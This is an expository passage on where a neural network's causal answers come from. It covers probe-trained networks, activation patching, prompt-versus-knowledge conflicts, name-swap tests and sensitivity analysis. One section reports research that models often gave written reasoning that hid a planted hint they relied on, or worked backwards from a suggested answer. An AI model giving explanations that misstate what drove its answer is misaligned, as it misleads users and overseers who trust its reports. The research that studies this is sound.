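A network that estimates effects well has a close to 1 and b close to 0. The offset b was 0.23 for the probe-only network and 0.39 for the mixed one, but about 0 for the network trained on observational records. The effect was negative in 27 of the 50 problems with confounding. The mixed network reversed the sign in 25 of those and the probe-only network in 24. Noise can't explain this, because an ideal reader of the same records would get the sign wrong only 19% to 45% of the time.

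The two networks did make some use of the records. When the true effect was positive, they tended to predict larger values for larger effects, with correlations of about 0.5. The strength of the bias varied between training runs, and a second mixed network reversed only 13 of the 27 negative effects.

Training and prompt conflict more directly here than in the main comparison, where both kinds of evidence were in the prompt. The probes pointed to a negative effect, but the weights carried an expectation of a positive one, which mostly prevailed.

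Xun retrained the networks with the sign of the effect chosen at random for each world, so that they could not learn to expect a particular sign. The sign of the confounding flipped with it, so the correlation still had the opposite sign to the effect. On worlds like those in training, the probe-only network had a slope ratio of 0.74, compared with 0.18 for the earlier version on the same test. This is the study's best evidence that a network can learn to infer the direction of an effect from interventional records.

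The retrained mixed network had a ratio of −0.06, so it had learned to make almost no use of its probes when observational records were present. This weakens the claim that the original mixed network could use probes all along. Some of its success may have come from a default assumption that effects are positive. Erasing the observational records from the retrained network's prompt would be a better test, because that network would have no such default to hide a failure to use the probes.

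On the CLadder problems, the expectation persisted after retraining. Xun had predicted that b would fall to zero, but it was 0.21. The retrained probe-only network responded to the true effects more than it could have by just reversing the correlation, while the mixed network largely followed the correlation's sign. Xun concludes that the expectation has two layers, one that balanced training data removes and another that reappears on unfamiliar problems, but acknowledges that the cause of the second layer is unknown.

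### Patching the observational records

Xun also used activation patching to look for where in the network the observational records determine its answer. For each world that the mixed network had reversed, Xun ran the network once with the real records and once with zeros in their place, then copied the activations at the records' positions from the second run into the first. A score of 1 means that patching moved the slope all the way to its value in the run with zeros.

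| Where the copied activations came from | Score |
|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 3 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Layers 4 to 6 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Layer 7, the last | 0 |

Copying activations at other positions changed the slope much less. A network trained from different starting weights gave similar results. Xun concludes that the switch is in the middle layers, at the observational records.

The scores for the earliest layers add little to the erasure experiment. The activations at a record's position there contain hardly anything except the record, so replacing them is close to replacing the record in the prompt. The last layer's score of 0 is also expected if the patch came after the final attention operation, because no later step could carry information from the records to the answer.

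The score was still above 0.8 in layer 6, which is more informative. By then the answer's position had been through nearly the whole network with the real records available, yet swapping the records' activations still moved the slope most of the way. Much of the records' influence must therefore reach the answer in the last layer, where Xun also found the strongest attention to them. This doesn't favour the middle layers over the others. A search for a few components responsible for the effect also failed. Patching the eight best candidates gave a score of 0.20, with an uncertainty range of −0.43 to 0.67.

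### What happened with a larger network

Xun repeated the comparison with larger networks of 0.93 billion weights. The network trained on mixed records reversed the sign in 14 of the 44 worlds for which it gave readable answers, and the one trained only on probes reversed it in 3 of 50. That resembles the earlier pattern, but the probe-only network now got only 14 signs right and gave flat answers in the other 33 worlds. The larger networks had trained for the same number of steps as the smaller ones but at a lower learning rate, so they may have needed more training.

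The small and large mixed networks also had trouble with different worlds. Of the 17 worlds that the small network had reversed and the large one could answer, the large one reversed only 6. By contrast, small networks trained from different starting weights mostly failed on the same worlds. The results from the larger networks are therefore weak evidence of what would happen at the scale of current language models. This study also differs greatly from those models in other ways, since its worlds came from one family of equations and its networks had a vocabulary of 41 symbols and no natural language.

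### Stories that contradict common knowledge

Language models have much more specific causal assumptions, and several studies have tested them with prompts that contradict those assumptions. In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave models stories such as one about a woman whose stressful job makes her lose sleep. The lack of sleep makes her unusually cheerful, and the cheerfulness sharpens her mind. In this story, the stressful job leads to happiness.

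To test more realistic content, they built stories from a database of causal claims collected from the web. They sorted the event pairs by whether the model itself classified the effect as atypical. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Stories and type of pair | Direct question | With step-by-step reasoning | Answer taken from a graph the model drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, typical | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
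| Written by a model, atypical | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web, typical | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web, atypical | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the model listed the causal graph of the whole story, and the team read the answer from the graph without asking the model again. The weights and the story stayed the same, so changing the request alone changed which source prevailed. In a related experiment, the team gave the model both its graph and the story and asked the question again, and most of the improvement disappeared.

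Some of the answers marked wrong may be more sensible than the scores suggest. One atypical pair linked the erosion of stream banks to higher prices through a chain of intermediate steps. Both the scoring and the method of reading an answer from a graph treat causation as transitive. A model that rejects such a long chain is still using its stored knowledge, but it may be using it to judge the chain rather than missing what the story claimed. The models tested were also old, mainly GPT-4o.

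In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with its "Thinking" mode on yes-or-no questions that each began with a causal premise.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy without further training |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with common knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | 90% or more |
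| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts common knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | About 50% |

Guessing would achieve 50% accuracy. But the question about cacti doesn't have a clear answer, because the premise adds an effect of rain without removing the others, and heavy rain could still drown the cacti. When the model answered directly, the prompt also invited it to "extrapolate beyond the given context". The low score shows that the models didn't consistently give the intended answer, but not that they couldn't accept the premise.

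CLadder's "anti-commonsensical" questions set up a much milder conflict than Ding and Zhang's worlds, such as the one where smoking prevents lung cancer. The CLadder questions swap in an odd variable, such as an effect on ear shape, instead of reversing a familiar effect. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* reports that GPT-4 scored 60.5% on them, compared with 62.3% on ordinary stories and 63.1% on stories with made-up words. In Ding and Zhang's worlds, accuracy depended heavily on the answer format.

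### Stored facts against statements in the prompt

Researchers have studied conflicts over plain facts in more detail than conflicts over causes. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that claimed Google had developed the iPhone and then repeated the sentence, stopping before the company's name. GPT-2 completed it with the false name in 96% of cases, and Pythia, with 6.9 billion weights, did so in about 70%.

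The attention heads that favoured the true name worked mainly by lowering the probability of the false one. Multiplying two attention values in GPT-2, or three in Pythia, by five raised the share of true answers to about 50% in both models. Neither the prompt nor the weights changed, so the balance between training and prompt depended on a small part of the computation.

That finding doesn't carry over well to other models and prompts. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, but similar changes in Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as which company had developed the iPhone, GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 5% to 49.8% without any change to its activations. Much of the prompt's apparent influence had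 come from GPT-2's tendency to repeat a sentence, which is a poor guide to whether it would accept a causal premise.

Recent models mostly follow a statement in the prompt that contradicts their training, but less often after they have given their own answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. When a sentence naming the wrong person came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that name 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first answered without the sentence, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In that case, all five models accepted the false name less often for famous facts than for obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, accepted it for 84.6% of the most obscure items but only 53.8% of the best known.

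Instructions made a larger difference. Some models followed the sentence nearly every time when told to rely only on the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. If causal claims behave like these facts, a model should resist a premise about smoking and cancer more than one about blaonges and goloneke, and asking it to assume a premise should work better than simply asserting it. But a causal question usually requires some stored knowledge even when the user wants the model to override the rest. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between the prompt and stored knowledge do substantial harm in tasks that need a lot of that knowledge, but little harm in other tasks.

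### Is the switch in the context?

Xun sums up the study as "the capability lives in the weights; the switch lives in the context". The second half is right in that changing the observational records changed the answers of a network with fixed weights. But the network's response to those records depends on a rule it learned in training, which is stored in the weights.

An experiment by Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder shows that training can change which source prevails. They trained small transformers on an invented network of facts until the transformers could combine two facts to answer a question. They then added premises that altered one fact. An everyday equivalent is "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" Answering correctly requires replacing the stored location of Paris but keeping the tower's. Other premises were irrelevant, like supposing that New York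 were in Canada in the example above, and the transformer should have ignored them.

When the team introduced such premises only in a later round of training, the transformers quickly learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned. They never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises, although these appeared in a third of the examples. When the team included the premises from the start, accuracy approached 100% on every kind of question. Both tests used the same kinds of questions, so the difference in which source prevailed came from the training.

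Researchers can also change the balance inside a trained model. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow an instruction to answer either from a statement in the prompt, such as "Paris is in England", or from stored knowledge. In one layer, they found a single direction in the activations that encoded which source the model would use, and changing the value along it switched the source. An instruction in the prompt can set this value, but the weights determine its effect. The same direction also worked in related models without this extra training, even when the prompt contained no instruction. Because the direction was found with a method based on distributed alignment search, the usual doubts about trained directions apply, but its success in models it wasn't fitted to makes an artefact less likely.

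A model doesn't necessarily settle on one rule during training, either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested language models at different points in training on examples with flipped labels, such as happy reviews marked as negative. The models repeatedly switched between following the examples in the prompt and following the associations they had memorised. On film reviews, small models consistently followed the memorised associations, while large ones often followed the prompt. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), earlier research found that the balance also depends on the mix of training tasks and on how informative the context is. Xun's observational network also shifted during training. Its predictions were closer to the results of interventions after 2,000 steps, but closer to the observational pattern by step 20,000.

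## How could one test where a given model's causal answer comes from?

Following the rule set out at the start, one can change a single possible source of the causal assumptions, keep the other sources and the survey's numbers fixed, and see whether the answer switches between 0.8 and 0.5. The table applies this test to a network that answers 0.8 when asked what would happen if everyone exercised.

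| Place | What to change | Result if the assumption is there | Main confound | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Retrain on texts or simulated worlds that credit a hidden cause instead of exercise | 0.8 becomes 0.5 | The new data also change the network's statistics or the rules it learns | Control of the training data, and retraining |
| Architecture | Remove the connection from X to Y, allow shared noise, and retrain on the same data | 0.8 becomes 0.5 | The new design may be worse at learning anything | Retraining |
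| Weights | Edit the activations that seem to hold the arrow | 0.8 becomes 0.5 | The edit may break the network or open a route it doesn't normally use | Weights |
| Prompt | Replace the causal premise with a rival one | 0.8 becomes 0.5 | The model may read the new wording as a different question | Prompt only |

Each test needs the same control question: how many of those who already exercise sleep well? The answer should stay at 0.8.

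Someone who has the training text but can't retrain the model can count causal claims or calculate influence scores, but these only suggest which text to remove. The architecture test is hardest to apply to a plain transformer, which has no separate connection from X to Y to take out.

### Changing the training and the prompt together

Testing one place at a time can miss an assumption that is present in two. Suppose we train two copies of a small network from the same starting weights. Most of their training examples are tables with no comment, which come from type A worlds for one copy and type C worlds for the other. We then give both copies the survey table, once without comment and once with the sentence "X was assigned at random". Ideally, they would answer as follows:

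| Training worlds | Silent prompt | Prompt says X was randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Type C | 0.5 | 0.8 |

When the prompt omits the sentence, the answer depends on which worlds the copy was trained on. In the copy trained on type C worlds, adding the sentence raises the answer from 0.5 to 0.8, so the prompt supplies the assumption. In the other copy, the sentence changes nothing because training already supplied an assumption that gives the same answer. A network that just outputs the conditional probability would answer 0.8 in all four cells.

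The copy trained on type C worlds also has to learn what the sentence means, and it can't learn that from type C worlds alone. If we randomise exercise in such a world, exercise and sleep become unrelated, and 50% of people sleep well whether they exercise or not. A network trained only on trials like these could learn to report the overall rate of good sleep, and would then answer 0.5 when given the survey table and the sentence. Both copies therefore need the same additional training on tables labelled as randomised, including some for treatments that work.

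Training the model on type A worlds instead of type C worlds raises the answer by 0.3 with the silent prompt and by 0 with the prompt that includes the sentence, an average of 0.15. Adding the sentence to the prompt also raises the answer by 0.15 on average, which might suggest that half of the answer comes from training and half from the prompt.

Now suppose both copies train on type C worlds, but only one gets the additional training on randomised tables.

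| Additional training | Silent prompt | Prompt says X was randomised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Randomised tables | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The averages are again 0.15 each, so the split is still 50:50. But either source was enough by itself in the first experiment, whereas in this one both were necessary. A single percentage for each source can't distinguish these situations, and it also depends on how often each prompt occurs. If 90% of prompts were silent, the average contribution of training in the first experiment would be 0.27 instead of 0.15.

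Real models show such interactions too. In *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Liu and Song (2024) gave five language models lists of variables from nine datasets, with or without meaningful names and with or without the measurements. They scored each model on the share of true causal links it found. On a heart-rhythm dataset, meaningful names raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.62 when the prompt had no measurements, but by only 0.09 when it did. On a cement dataset, names added 0.26 without measurements and 0.87 with them. No single number could summarise how much names helped in these results, though the scores also varied a lot with the order of the columns, and the models are now old.

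Cai and colleagues also rearranged the measurements to fit a graph with every arrow reversed. GPT-4 Turbo's answers still mostly matched the original graph. On a dataset of family heights, the answers matched it perfectly before and after the change. The team concludes that the model largely ignored the measurements and relied on the variable names. Relying on names is not always a mistake, since observational data often don't determine an arrow's direction.

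### Changing the names

Someone who can only send prompts can still change the variable names. The survey table is symmetrical, so swapping the labels "exercise" and "sleep" leaves every number where it was. Suppose a model answers 0.8 when asked what would happen if everyone exercised and 0.5 when asked what would happen if everyone slept well. The numbers can't explain the difference. If the difference persists when the columns change places and disappears when they are called X and Y, the names must have triggered a stored assumption.

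Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, used this kind of swap on five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. (This is a different Ma from the one who worked on CausalFM.) In one of their 25 tasks, the model had to predict how far a beam bends, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. Depth and width were equal in all five worked examples, so the examples could not show which mattered more. The models' predictions generally followed the names. When the team swapped the two names, the predicted relationship reversed in 68.6% of 2,500 comparisons, and with neutral names the predictions typically favored neither variable.

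The team then added examples that contradicted the names and estimated how much of each prediction still came from the names. This share ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 0.17 to 1 between tasks. With twenty examples, it fell towards zero as more of them contradicted the names. So a percentage can be meaningful, but only for a particular model, task and set of examples.

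Replacing names with neutral labels is a cruder test. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced names in CLadder questions, such as "smoking" with X1 and "cancer" with X2, but kept the probabilities. Five models with up to 14 billion weights answered without step-by-step reasoning. Their average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2% on interventional questions but stayed at about 51% on observational questions. The new labels made no difference on questions that already used made-up words. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models relied on remembered associations between familiar words, and that accuracy didn't fall just because relabelled questions are harder in general.

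But accuracy of about 51% on yes-or-no questions is close to guessing, so it could hardly fall further. The same goes for the made-up words, where the models either scored near chance or gave nearly the same answer every time. The relabelling also introduced errors into some questions, and the confusing text may have caused some of the drop. One question became "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?", and in another the outcome is X3 in the data but X2 in the question.

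Larger models had a similar drop, averaging 6.7 points across nine of them, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost 3.2 points. Dettki and colleagues found less dependence on names in their stories about two causes of one effect. When they replaced the names with random ten-character strings, most models still relied on the stated causal links more than the students did, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed. Irrelevant text did more harm when the names were random, which suggests that familiar words also help a model keep track of a story. A drop in accuracy after renaming therefore doesn't show that a model had ignored the premises.

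### Reversing the premise

An outsider can also reverse the causal premise. With the columns labelled X and Y, they first tell the model that X affects Y, then that Y affects X, adding each time that nothing affects both. The answer for do(X=1) should change from 0.8 to 0.5, and the answer for do(Y=1) from 0.5 to 0.8. If the answers change this way with X and Y but not with the labels "exercise" and "sleep", the model can apply the premise, and its stored knowledge is probably interfering.

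In an early test of this type, *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) asked models whether a number was divisible by 6, then asked again under the supposition that it was divisible by 3. GPT-3.5 was almost always right on the first question but wrong more than 25% of the time on the second. More recent models do better, but even the two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were far from perfect on *The Illusion of What If* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions with counterfactual premises.

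*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) reverses the answer by changing the question instead. One question is whether rising umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and its partner is whether the monsoon season causes both. The right answers are "no" and "yes". The team trains a model on one question from each pair and tests it on the other, so a model that repeats the answer to the most similar training question will be wrong. This is a good way to catch matching by topic, but it can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt, because the right answers agree with common knowledge.

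### Double counterfactual consistency

A further check is to undo the change and see whether the original answer returns. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this double counterfactual consistency in *Better Think Thrice*. The model answers a question, makes up a change to it and answers the changed question, then reverses the change and answers again. It is consistent if its first and third answers match, so the test doesn't require an answer key.

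The team tested six open models with between 3 billion and about 14 billion weights. On school maths problems, most models were right more often than they were consistent. When predicting the inputs or outputs of short computer programs, they were generally consistent more often than they were right. They did badly on both measures on competition maths. Lin and colleagues take the school maths result as a sign that the models had memorised answers. The models may instead be bad at inventing and reversing changes. In some of the failures the team examined, the model had not reversed its change correctly.

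The method can also filter answers by having a model try again until its first and third answers agree, which took about four attempts on average. This substantially improved accuracy on maths problems with an added condition, but had mixed results on altered programming problems and brought little or no gain on the original maths problems.

Comparing only the first and third answers isn't enough to locate a causal assumption. Suppose we apply the method to the survey and write the changes ourselves.

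| Premise in the prompt | Model that uses the premise | Model that copies the conditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| X affects Y, and nothing affects both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A common switch drives both, and X does not affect Y | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Original premise restored | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both models are consistent, and only the middle answer distinguishes them. The third answer is still useful, because a return to 0.8 makes it less likely that the drop to 0.5 was random variation. But in the standard version of the method, the model writes all three answers in one text, so it could copy its first answer as its third. Lin and colleagues point out a similar shortcut when models are trained with consistency as the reward, and suggest running the steps separately where this matters.

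### Did the model use the assumption it stated?

A model's own explanation is the easiest evidence to collect, but the assumption it states may have had no influence on the answer. If we ask a language model why 80% would sleep well, it might write that nothing else affects both exercise and sleep. The model could have divided 0.4 by 0.5 and added that sentence because textbooks contain similar ones.

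Researchers often study this by planting a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem whose prompt suggested that the answer was 4. Analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value that would produce it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and co-authors found in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason acknowledged a hint in less than 20% of the cases where they relied on it. Such models still tend to report their reasoning more faithfully than models without this training.

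These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. A simple text search counts any mention of the hint, while a stricter judge may count only statements that the hint affected the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports rates from 69.7% to 82.6%, depending on how strict the classifier is.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research, including 2025 work by Emmons and co-authors, which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can divide 0.4 by 0.5 without writing out any steps, but it probably needs them to adjust for several recorded confounders, so an assumption that appears as a step in that adjustment is more likely to have affected the answer.

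We can test whether a model uses a particular statement by editing it. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edits checklists and other intermediate results that a model writes before making a decision, leaves the original input alone, and checks whether the decision changes as it should. For the survey, we could replace "nothing affects both" with "an undemanding job explains both" and let the model finish. If it still answers 0.8, it isn't using the statement.

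An answer of 0.5 would show that the sentence can influence the answer, but the model might still have chosen the original sentence to justify an answer it had already reached. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) therefore also requires that the written reasoning capture everything in the prompt that affects the answer. We could test this by adding "a colleague of mine got 0.5" to the original prompt. If the answer fell to 0.5 and the explanation now cited a hidden common cause without mentioning the colleague, the colleague's remark would have determined the answer, and the model would have used the causal assumption only to justify it.

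### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Even if all these tests indicate that the answer of 0.8 depends on the assumption that nothing affects both exercise and sleep, and that this assumption came from the training data, Model C could still be true. Once we know where an assumption came from, we know whose evidence to check, but we can't learn from the network's inner workings whether people with undemanding jobs both exercise more and sleep better.

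Sensitivity analysis measures how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. One common version, the marginal sensitivity model, assumes that a hidden trait can multiply or divide a person's odds of receiving the treatment by at most a factor Γ (gamma). In the survey, half the people exercise, so the overall odds are 1 to 1. If Γ is 2, the odds for people with any particular hidden trait must lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

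We can work out what this implies for the survey. Among people who exercise, 20% sleep badly. With Γ at 2, people who would sleep badly despite exercising can be at most twice as common among non-exercisers, or 40%. At least 60% of non-exercisers would therefore sleep well if they exercised, and the share of the whole population that would sleep well is at least

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

The same reasoning gives the other limits.

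| Γ | Share who would sleep well if everyone exercised | Smallest possible average effect of exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.7 to 0.85 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 0.87 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 to 0.875 | 0 |
| No limit | 0.4 to 0.9 | −0.2 |

The conclusion that exercise helps holds for any hidden confounder with a Γ below 4. At a Γ of 4, exercise might have no effect on sleep. For example, half the population could have a trait that guarantees good sleep, with 80% of that half exercising compared with 20% of everyone else. Model B has this pattern, with good sleep itself as the trait. In model C, the job only partly determines sleep, so it has to influence exercise more strongly to produce the same table, and Γ is about 7.9.

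We can't learn the true size of Γ from the data. But a sleep researcher can discuss whether anything could multiply the odds of exercising by four and also determine how well people sleep, and that question is easier to answer than whether any confounder exists at all.

Most methods must redo the calculation for each dataset, question and value of Γ. In *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) trained a PFN to do the calculation in one step. Given a dataset, a person's recorded characteristics, a treatment and a value of Γ, the network estimates the lower and upper limits.

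Training it was harder than training Do-PFN or CausalFM, because a simulated world supplies its own true effect but not the limits on what other worlds with the same data would allow. The team had to compute these for each world. For the upper limit, they searched for the hidden-variable distribution that maximises

(expected outcome under the treatment) − λ × (strength of confounding),

while keeping the observed data the same. A large λ makes confounding expensive and gives a narrow range, and a small λ gives a wide one. Working through 50 values of λ, each time starting from the previous solution, traces how the limit changes with Γ. A similar search gives the lower limit.

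Training the network on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,024 rows each took just under 20 hours on one graphics card. In tests, all on new simulated datasets, its 90% uncertainty ranges contained the true upper limit 90.3% of the time and the true lower limit 89.5% of the time. These ranges were for the limits, not for the treatment effect itself.

Javurek and colleagues considered training the network to directly predict the outcome under treatment and taking a range from its predictions. They rejected this because the data can't show where the true value lies between the limits, so any such prediction would be "purely driven by the prior construction". One example is the answer of 0.71 to the exercise survey, which came from a simulator with 70% type A worlds.
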